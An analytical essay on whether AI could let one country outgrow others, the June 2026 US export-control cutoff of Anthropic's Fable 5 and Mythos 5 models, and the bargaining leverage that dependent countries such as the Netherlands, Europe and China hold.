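The economist Charles Jones expects any acceleration to be much slower. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that we each have 100 million times more transistors on our desktops than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer calculates instantly, but a person still has to decide what to calculate, and Jones calls such slow steps "weak links". In a model he published with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in 2019, growth could explode if AI took over all production and research, but the tasks that machines couldn't do might hold it back.

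Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks that are all essential, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, *t*, of less than 1. Suppose AI could do an unlimited amount of some tasks, and those tasks account for a share *c* of the economy's costs. Output would then be multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − c))^(t/(1−t))

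Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so with *t* at 0.5, unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. The paper takes all the thinking work that people could do remotely to be a third of GDP. Unlimited amounts of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth if *t* is 0.3, raise it by half if *t* is 0.5, and more than triple it if *t* is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their simulations of the future.

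In one simulation, machines keep improving at the rate they have across American private business. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be if the growth rate stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

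The 10 percent rate in the earlier example is therefore close to the faster simulation's result for 2040. To reach a 55 percent share, the country would have to sustain that rate for twenty years and keep most of the gains. The simulations cover only the United States, and the paper is marked as preliminary.

In *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Conversable Economist finds Jones's reasoning persuasive. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows for, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

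Most of this disagreement is about how long some tasks will still need humans. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the last of these will be checking the AI's work, and argues that even if this oversight were only 1 percent of the work, it could hold back an economy in which AI did the other 99 percent. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can explode despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. No economy has come close to either scenario, so past data can't settle the question.

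Physical limits would slow the leader too. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, assume that a country's AI capabilities grow quickly at first and then level off as it runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. Foreign resources can delay this leveling off, so a country that wanted to keep growing fast might become more dependent on others. Their model is qualitative, and they haven't fitted it to data.

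### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI research could escape some of these limits, because so much of it happens on computers. Leicht expects American companies to use their best models to build the next ones while preventing competitors from doing the same. He says Anthropic's Fable model already has limits on its use for frontier AI research. Open-weight models have lagged by an average of about four months on general tests this year, and the gap could widen if companies do as Leicht expects. Seeing what the leading models did has also made it easier for developers of open models to follow, and Leicht thinks they will see less as companies restrict access.

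The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show a runaway process. Anthropic found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. It was judging its own work, but an AI company has little commercial reason to understate how useful its models are.

The finding still leaves room for a substantial speed-up. If AI eliminated half the time a research project takes, the work would go twice as fast. To make it ten times faster, AI would have to eliminate nine tenths of the time. A company could hand nearly all of its programming to AI and still not double its research speed if its researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next.

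*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines several such bottlenecks. For example, AI agents may lack the judgement to choose good research questions, or a company may run short of computing power for experiments and training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that AI has to improve in two ways for progress to keep accelerating. It must become able to do more of the research tasks that now need people, because the tasks left to people would otherwise limit the pace of progress. It must also need less computing power to run, so that the same chips can support more automated researchers. Otherwise the number of automated researchers stays fixed, and in the paper's model a fixed number can't sustain exponential growth.

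Whether these bottlenecks protect other countries depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, research slows everywhere, but least in the United States, where five companies own over 70 percent of the world's supply. If researchers are scarce, the American lead looks much less secure. About 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*.

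### Copying a leader, or buying from it

Davidson is least sure whether a leader could stop others from copying it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power. Forethought therefore concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

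A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks such secrets would become easier to keep once AI did the research, because no human employees would know them well enough to leak them and foreign governments couldn't plant human spies among the researchers. This may be right about training methods, but foreign engineers can still buy the products the leader sells and take them apart.

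If other countries can follow the leader, a constant delay reduces their share of world output only slightly. Suppose the leader's growth jumps from 3 to 10 percent, and the rest of the world makes the same jump four months later. The leader's share of world output rises from 25 percent to 25.4 percent and then stays there. With a delay of a year, it rises to about 26 percent. Leicht similarly concedes that, in the near term, learning about a new material a few months early makes little difference if a factory needs 24 months to turn it into a product.

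The delay matters more if growth keeps accelerating. On a curve like Forethought's, output would become infinite at some date. If the rest of the world follows the leader along this curve four months behind, the leader's share of world output is still below 26 percent ten years before that date, when its output is growing at about 10 percent a year. The share is 31 percent one year before the date and reaches half only two months before it, when the leader's next doubling will take a single month. A lead of a few months can therefore produce the dominance that Leicht fears, but only if the world is changing far faster than even the 30 percent forecasts imply.

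Selling AI abroad also spreads growth. Davidson describes American models telling workers in German factories how to build better robots. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would make a lot of money from such sales, and many of the new machines would be in other countries. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the gains.

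A country can't easily both outgrow others and have leverage over them. To outgrow them, a leader such as the United States has to keep its best AI at home. But a threat to withhold American models is weak against a country that has never relied on them. To make other countries dependent, the leader has to sell them good models, which helps their economies grow. It could compromise by exporting year-old models, for example, but Chinese open-weight models would often be better.

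Inventing a technology first may not be enough to keep a country ahead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through their whole economies. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was better at using machine tools across many industries, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. By this reasoning, a country with slightly worse AI models could outperform the leader if more of its firms used them well.

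Ding's argument is more reassuring about growth than about dependence. A country whose firms all use rented American models may grow as fast as the United States and still be badly exposed if access is cut off. It would be much safer if its firms used open-weight models on the country's own chips, even if it grew a little more slowly.

### Small gains can come with large losses

Losing an input can ruin an economy even if having more of it would add little to growth. More electricity, for example, would not make the American economy much bigger, but most of the economy would stop without it.

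The weak-links model shows why. The table varies the supply of one input while holding all others fixed. That input accounts for 4 percent of costs, and the elasticity of substitution between it and everything else is 0.5.

| Supply of the input | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | +4.2% |
| Ten times as much | +3.7% |
| Twice as much | +2.0% |
| Half as much | −3.8% |
| A tenth as much | −26% |
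| A hundredth as much | −80% |

These numbers are illustrative and leave out the substitutes people would find, but they show that dependence can be dangerous even when growth is slow. Jones sees the same asymmetry in AI's risks, because weak links delay the benefits while damage to a single link can do great harm. He is thinking of criminals using AI to hack the financial system, but the logic also applies to a foreign government that can switch off something the system needs.

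For now, organisations cut off from AI can limit their lasting losses by going back to older methods, but they lose that option as they give those methods up. A factory that had just replaced its steam engine with electric motors could have brought the engine back if the power failed. A century later, the factory has no engine and no staff who would know how to run one. The loss from a power cut kept growing long after electrification had stopped adding much to growth. A hospital's dependence on AI could grow in the same way if it stops training people to do what its models do, even in a country whose growth rate never rises above 2 or 3 percent.

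Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme version of this dependence that he presents as unlikely. AI becomes a critical input for most of the world's firms, and the few companies that control it can harm a whole country by denying it access, which he compares to a national strike. His scenario doesn't require an economic boom, and GDP might even shrink. But rivals must find it hard and expensive to catch up with the leading models, so cheap open-weight models would weaken this threat too.

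A buyer could also keep the AI it has and lose only the newer versions. Jones and Tonetti estimate that about 87 percent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, even with their existing machines improving at the historical rate. The estimate is rough because it relies on an AI research tool to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when. But it suggests that a country stuck with old models might barely notice in the first year and be far poorer after several decades. The supplier would have to withhold new versions for all that time, while the buyer looked for another source or built its own.

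## Who can cut off foreign users, and what happened in June 2026?

The US government is the only one known to have cut foreign users off from a frontier model, which it did for 18 days in June 2026. The company involved, Anthropic, had its own rules about who could use its models and was already fighting another part of the US government in court.

### Eighteen days

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use its hacking skills for defence, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including France, Japan and India, had access. They worked in sectors such as energy,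 water and health.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. It required a licence before Anthropic supplied either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order applied to a bank in Frankfurt, a Canadian student in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers.

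Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that its other models were unaffected.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, though each side had an obvious interest in its own version. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the flaw was serious and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the flaw was minor and that other companies' public models could do the same things.

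Access came back in stages:

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing partners in several countries |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected American organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Selected American organisations, with talks on adding others |

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. A third letter, on 30 June, ended the requirement for both models.

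Lutnick's public explanation was vague. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

Fable returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still coordinating with the government on expanding Mythos access to the foreign partners who had lost it. The government therefore kept a say over who used Mythos even after dropping the legal requirement.

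### Is using a model an export?

Congress and earlier administrations designed export controls for things that leave the country, such as chips or copies of a model's weights. But when someone in Paris uses Fable, the model stays on Anthropic's servers. If such use isn't an export, the Commerce Department may have had no authority to stop it, and a later threat to cut off foreign users would be weaker.

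Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual public consultation. Commerce had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick's letter cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

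The second power is a strange basis for an order that covered Canadians. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

The treatment of remote use was just as unusual. Commerce had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, as long as they didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

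The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, so giving it access amounts to handing over some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing Fable to ordinary software. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version that people write and read, can count as an export. Giving them the version that the computer runs does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing the program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying Fable through its answers should make access one.

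Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The law controls information necessary for developing or using certain restricted items, including tools for cyberattacks, so a particular answer from a model might itself be a controlled export. But this argument would justify blocking only the dangerous answers, and the letter blocked the whole model. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute.

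He calls the legal framework plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review calls its backing novel and uncertain. I think the government's position is strong for model weights and the employees who handle them, but weak for ordinary users.

An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court probably had little reason to decide that question.

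These doubts did not help anyone who lost access in June. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening, because a company that guesses wrong about an export control can face criminal penalties. A government can switch off a model for a week without being sure it would win in court, but it would need to be much surer before threatening a cutoff of several years, unless Congress first gave it clearer authority.

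### Allies look for an exemption

The G7 leaders met at Évian, in France, from 15 to 17 June. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, said widening access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Clubic reports that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, considered unrestricted access to advanced models essential for democracies to protect their critical infrastructure.

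The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). He concluded from the episode that countries needed to build more of their own AI and use more suppliers. European politicians who agree on little else also called for AI sovereignty, including Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and the right-wing nationalists Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

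The European Union had particular reason to be annoyed, because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But at the summit, European officials were more interested in getting access back than in arguing about the order. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the leaders that it was in everyone's "mutual interest" for Europeans to use the best models, because the European and American financial systems are connected. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) describes the Europeans as lobbying the United States to consider them a trusted partner.

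This phrase came from an idea that delegates had discussed with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, which was to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites diplomats who said the partners could be countries or companies.

Such a scheme would have given the United States more leverage over each of the allies asking for it. When a ban covers all foreigners, no government has a reason to concede anything, because no concession would win it an exemption. If some countries can be exempt, each has something to bargain for, and Washington can threaten to revoke one country's exemption without cutting off the rest. The allies still had good reason to ask, since an exemption would have been better than no access.

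The summit ended without an agreement. The White House said only that it was keeping communication open with its allies, and Clubic reports that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption. Ten days after the dinner, Lutnick's second letter created a group of "trusted partners", but all its members were American organisations. The third letter removed the ban that the scheme was meant to get around.

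In early July, Chatham House still described the G7 scheme as talk. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners for the most advanced AI only in some cases. Foreign organisations again had to hope that Anthropic would add them to its list of Mythos partners, and the company now cleared additions with the government.

### A cutoff without a demand

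The United States did not ask other countries for anything in return for access. The letter of 12 June explained how Anthropic could apply for licences, and accounts of the summit describe allies making requests of Washington, not the reverse. The closest thing to a foreign concession came in late June, when the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs to AI. Axios points out that they joined while the United States was still restricting their access to frontier models. The timing suggests a link, but governments usually take months to negotiate such agreements, and Europeans had their own reasons for wanting secure supplies.

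The cutoff probably did little economic harm. Fable had been public for three days, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt a business around it. Users could go back to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which many had been using the week before, or switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so they lost only what Fable did better than those models.

Some users were more exposed. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for software that automatically adopts a provider's latest model, since it could have switched to Fable without anyone deciding to. The foreign organisations that used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems may have had no good replacement, because rival models were weaker at this.

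A much wider cutoff of the same length would still have been bearable for a large economy. Losing most American models for 18 days would cost Europe about €5 billion, based on a rough estimate of €110 billion a year. The cost would be about €35 billion if output fell by 4 percent, as it might in a shortage of computing power. Both figures are probably too high, and the actual order covered two models from one company.

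The events of June 2026 are therefore good evidence of how fast a government can end access and of its willingness to cut off close allies, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a country would change a law or policy to regain access.

The June order may still have changed what governments expect. Before June, a buyer could think that no American administration would pull a leading product from American companies' customers. That is harder to believe now, which makes a threat to cut off access more credible. But the United States reversed the order in under three weeks. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that officials wanted a quick resolution because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that Washington is willing to impose a short cutoff but would find a long one difficult.

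### The government's power over the company

Although the order was aimed at foreigners, it seems to have won more concessions from Anthropic, an American company, than from any foreign state. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, a large amount of computing power for government research, and quick warnings about ways around its safeguards. Some of this continued work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so not all of it resulted from the order.

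Until 12 June, Anthropic largely decided who could use Mythos. It picked the Glasswing partners and negotiated directly with the EU. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of the new models. When the Commerce Department issued a legal order, the company complied within hours.

Companies also cut customers off without any government telling them to. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, even if they operated outside China. In August 2026, OpenAI said it planned to end access for Cursor, a popular programming tool, after SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, bought the company. Cursor is American, so domestic customers can also lose access to a model for reasons they can't control.

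A single company can threaten much less economic damage than a government can. If AI makes up 5 percent of buyers' costs and the elasticity is 3, losing a supplier with a 19 percent share, like the largest on OpenRouter, raises buyers' costs by about 0.5 percent. Losing all of a country's companies, if they hold 85 percent of the market, raises costs by almost ten times as much. To have leverage on that scale, the US government would have to restrict OpenAI, Google and the others as well as Anthropic.

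The government may be able to cut off foreign users without sending every AI company a letter. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but at first released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request. It was not under an order, and it described the limited release as a short-term step. Still, foreigners outside that group had to wait for the model, even though no law barred them from using it.

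An executive order of 2 June had already asked companies to submit their most capable models for government testing 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary. Chatham House notes that the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that the threshold for which models count is classified.

Transformer overstated the law when it concluded that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. But a company that saw Anthropic refuse a request and then receive an order would think carefully before refusing the next request.

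### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic had refused the government before. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, labelled the company a "supply chain risk" to national security, a designation no American company had received before. Anthropic was still fighting it in court in July. On 5 June, a presidential directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Some experts saw the directive as a response to this dispute. Yet, according to Chatham House, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against foreign adversaries.

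Anthropic held out for months when the government could take away its contracts, but for only a few hours when the government could prosecute it. A state that wants to use its companies against other countries therefore needs the power to prosecute them, since being a large customer isn't enough.

The quarrel may also have influenced the June order. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to place similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities. Officials may have seen a real danger and been quicker to act because they disliked the company.

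Which motive was stronger hardly matters to users in Paris or Delhi. They lost access because of a dispute between an American company and its own government, and no concession by France or India would have ended it. So a country can be badly exposed to such disputes without anyone gaining leverage over it.

### Who would want the next cutoff?

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving foreigners. It had recently filed confidentially for an initial public offering, and its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion. The risk of having to cut off a country suddenly made its future sales less certain. At the G7 lunch, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment over AI. Frieden expects powerful threats to face this kind of domestic opposition.

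The government had conflicting aims of its own. In March, the same Commerce Department had invited American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export (US Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). A senior official said then that continued American leadership in AI depended on being able to export it to allies. Officials who believe this would presumably resist a long ban on those allies.

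That resistance gives foreign users only limited protection. Anthropic objected publicly from the first evening, but it still took 18 days and a list of new commitments to get the order lifted. Other American developers would also gain customers from a ban on a competitor's model, so the industry may not always unite against one.

Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so American customers lost Fable too, and the government was damaging its own economy every day the order lasted. This may have shortened the cutoff. Blocking a single country would be easier, since companies can already refuse service by location or billing address, although some people would get around this with a virtual private network. Checking nationality is harder, especially when a customer's software uses the model on behalf of thousands of other people.

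Companies now have a reason to build such checks, because a developer that can identify its foreign users could obey the next order without cutting off its American customers. The checks would also let the United States ban foreign users with less harm to itself, and would make a threat to do so easier to believe.

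## What can dependent countries bargain with?

The June order hurt American companies and customers as well as foreign ones. A supplier's own losses weaken its threat, so a buyer that can increase those losses should have to concede less.

*International Power* (Liu and Yang 2024) also uses the equal-split rule, under which the buyer concedes half the difference between its loss from a cutoff and the supplier's. Suppose the buyer would lose 100 and the supplier 20. Avoiding the cutoff saves them 120 in total, and each gains 60 if the buyer concedes 40. If the buyer can raise the supplier's loss to 70, it concedes only 15.

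Retaliation usually costs the country that uses it something too, and the supplier can respond with threats of its own.

| Situation | Buyer's loss | Supplier's loss | Buyer concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Retaliation costs the supplier 50 and the buyer nothing | 100 | 70 | 15 |
| Retaliation costs the supplier 50 and the buyer 30 | 130 | 70 | 30 |
| Retaliation costs the supplier 50 and the buyer 60 | 160 | 70 | 45 |
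| As in the second row, but the supplier adds tariffs that cost the buyer 60 and itself 10 | 160 | 80 | 40 |

Retaliation improves the buyer's bargain only if it would hurt the supplier more than the buyer. In the fourth row, the buyer would do better not to threaten retaliation, and in the last row, the tariffs cancel the buyer's entire gain.

Liu and Yang also find that a threat to stop selling is stronger than a threat to stop buying. A country that loses an import loses all the value it got above the price, while a competitive producer that loses a customer saves most of the cost of serving it. Comparing trade since 2000 with records of diplomatic contact, they find that two countries negotiate more when one becomes more dependent on the other, and that the link is stronger for dependence on imports than on export markets. The records cover how often countries talked but not who gave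 way. These findings suggest looking first at what dependent countries sell to the United States and its AI companies.

### The Dutch and their machines

The Netherlands should have strong bargaining power because ASML, a Dutch company, has no rival in the most advanced lithography. To test this, Dylan, a former policy lead at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials for *Challenges to Chokepoints*. The interviews covered the talks of 2022 to 2024, when the United States wanted the Dutch to stop ASML from selling some of its older machines to China.

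The Dutch government agreed to export controls in January 2023, imposed them in June, and then let ASML keep shipping some machines under licence. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29 percent that year. Dylan reports that the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and that the Dutch revoked licences soon after the Americans found out about the shipments. The Dutch may therefore not have used their position to buy time, although it looks as if they did.

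The United States also had a way to act without Dutch consent. Its foreign direct product rule applies American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. One official called it a "pistol on the table". The former American officials said they had refrained from using it mainly to protect the alliance, and partly because foreign companies might redesign their products to avoid American parts. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

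Former officials may be reluctant to admit that a small ally deterred them. The Dutch also seem never to have made a threat, so we can't learn from the interviews how Washington would have responded to one. Still, if American officials didn't take the industry's most famous chokepoint into account, other countries should be careful about relying on theirs.

Dylan concludes that a country must meet three conditions: it has an asset that the stronger power can't easily replace, it would lose less than the stronger power if it withheld that asset, and it can withstand escalation. With ASML, the Netherlands meets the first condition but probably fails the second. American AI chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, so to hurt American AI, the Dutch would have to stop sales to TSMC, ASML's largest customer. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels,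 2026) reports that less than 1 percent of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe, so European customers could not make up for the lost sales. ASML's light sources come from San Diego, and the United States could withhold them in return.

If the Netherlands halted deliveries of ASML's chipmaking machines, the harm would also come too late. Machines already in the factories would keep printing chips, so American AI companies might not notice for a year or more, while Dutch users could lose access to a rented AI model the same day. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who work alongside the machines would hurt sooner.

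Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026) argues that American controls on lithography sales to China work only if the Dutch cooperate. The Netherlands can bargain with that cooperation, at least while Washington prefers to act with Dutch consent. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Dutch and Japanese governments 150 days to match American controls. After that, American rules would apply to any machine containing any American component. The Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against the bill.

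### Chips, memory and electricity

Taiwan could do far more damage, because a halt at TSMC would stop most new AI chips. On Liu and Yang's measure, Taiwan has a high degree of power over many countries because of its semiconductors, but the measure covers trade and leaves out defence. Taiwan relies on American weapons and hopes for American help against a Chinese attack, so it could hardly risk a break with Washington over access to an AI model.

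South Korea could apply more targeted pressure by withholding the high-bandwidth memory chips used in AI processors. If it stopped exporting them, production of new processors would slow once stocks ran out, probably within months. The only large maker outside South Korea is Micron, an American company, which could not quickly replace its two bigger rivals, SK Hynix and Samsung. But those two would lose some of their best customers, and South Korea depends on the United States for its defence.

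Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to treat such positions as a way to apply pressure, since that would invite a confrontation. It suggests that mutual dependence should instead give all sides a reason for restraint. But this dependence will restrain Washington only if officials there think an ally might use its position, and the Dutch interviews suggest that they don't.

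The Gulf states have electricity, land and money. Their governments control all three directly, so they are easier to bargain with than a private company's products. The United Arab Emirates could cut the power to a data centre within minutes, but it would wreck its own investment, and most American computing power is elsewhere. Withholding money takes longer to have an effect. An investor can't easily take money out of a finished data centre, but it can refuse to pay for the next one. That refusal would matter to AI developers that spend much more on infrastructure than they earn in revenue.

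Such assets seem more useful as offers than as threats. ORF America's *Beyond ASML* describes how MGX, an investment company set up by the Emirati government, could take on risks in chipmaking that private investors won't. The Emirates got better access to American chips in 2025 while planning a huge campus with American companies, a project the United States wanted and the Emirates could pay for.

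### Europe's customers

Europe's main asset is its market. Serving one more customer costs an AI company much less than the customer pays, so losing Europe could hurt it badly. Liu and Yang's reasoning would make Europe's market a weak bargaining asset, but they assume that producers earn no profit.

In the earlier rough example, Europe spends €100 billion a year on AI and would lose about €110 billion a year if American suppliers with 85 percent of the market left. Those suppliers would lose €85 billion a year in sales. If half of that would have been profit, their loss would be about €43 billion. If the two sides split the gains from continued supply equally, Europe would concede about €34 billion a year.

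The result depends on whether the companies could find other customers. Leicht points out in *Import Imperatives* that a provider can easily move computing power from foreign users to domestic ones or to training new models. If American companies could resell all the capacity Europe used, they would lose almost nothing, and Europe's concession would rise to about €55 billion.

Europe can't credibly answer an AI cutoff by banning American AI, because a ban would cause the same loss of access that Washington had threatened. It could instead use taxes, regulation or public contracts against other American products. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, according to Brookings, and access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave. But most of that €2 trillion is unrelated to AI, and redirecting even a small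 part of it would take years. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let public bodies consider factors besides price when they buy cloud and AI services. Brookings doubts that the draft would change many purchases.

### What China got for its minerals

China has shown what retaliation can win from the United States. It first required export licences, from August 2023, for gallium and germanium, a metal used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. The Biden administration still tightened its controls on chip technology in December 2024. China then banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and certain very hard materials to the United States, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

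In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences to export seven rare earths. On 29 September the US Commerce Department issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any foreign firm they owned at least half of. On 9 October China announced much broader controls. Companies anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese licence to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Henry Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, describes this requirement as a close copy of American practice.

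Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software, according to *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (Tom's Hardware). He and President Xi Jinping then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

| The United States | China |
|---|---|
| Suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspended the October controls for a year |
| Dropped the threatened 100 percent tariff | Suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony |
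| Halved a tariff linked to the drug fentanyl, from 20 to 10 percent | Promised to stop shipping certain fentanyl ingredients |
| Delayed port fees on Chinese ships | Delayed its own port fees |
| Extended a pause on other tariffs | Resumed buying soybeans and ended investigations of American chip companies |

The first row shows the clearest exchange. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* states that Washington suspended the rule in return for relief on rare earths. The same department issued that rule and ordered the AI cutoff in June 2026, so a foreign government has at least once gotten that department to suspend an export restriction. A country that had lost access to American models would want a similar suspension.

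It was still a limited victory. The Affiliates Rule was only a month old, and both sides mostly returned to their September positions. Trump still refused to sell China Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips. China also had leverage beyond minerals. It had stopped ordering American soybeans, which hurt farmers, a key source of Trump's support, according to TRT World's *China extends suspension of extra tariffs on US goods for one year*.

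China can still restrict mineral exports again. Its licensing requirements of April 2025 stayed in force after the trade deal with the United States, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*, a Romanian report based on a Spanish news agency. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) had claimed that the deal would effectively eliminate China's current and proposed mineral controls. In November 2026 China extended the pause on its October controls only to 10 January 2027, and the pause on its gallium ban to 27 January. General licensing rules and a ban on sales to the American military remain.

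The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) reports that American officials have complained that China isn't supplying what it promised. In late November Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, so its need for rare earths evidently hadn't deterred it from applying new pressure.

The controls worked as well as they did because China met all three of Dylan's conditions. It refined 91 percent of the world's rare earths used in magnets in 2024, and new suppliers were years away. Restricting them hurt China much less than it hurt foreign makers of cars and weapons. China could also withstand escalation because it has a huge economy and its own AI companies, and it doesn't need American protection.

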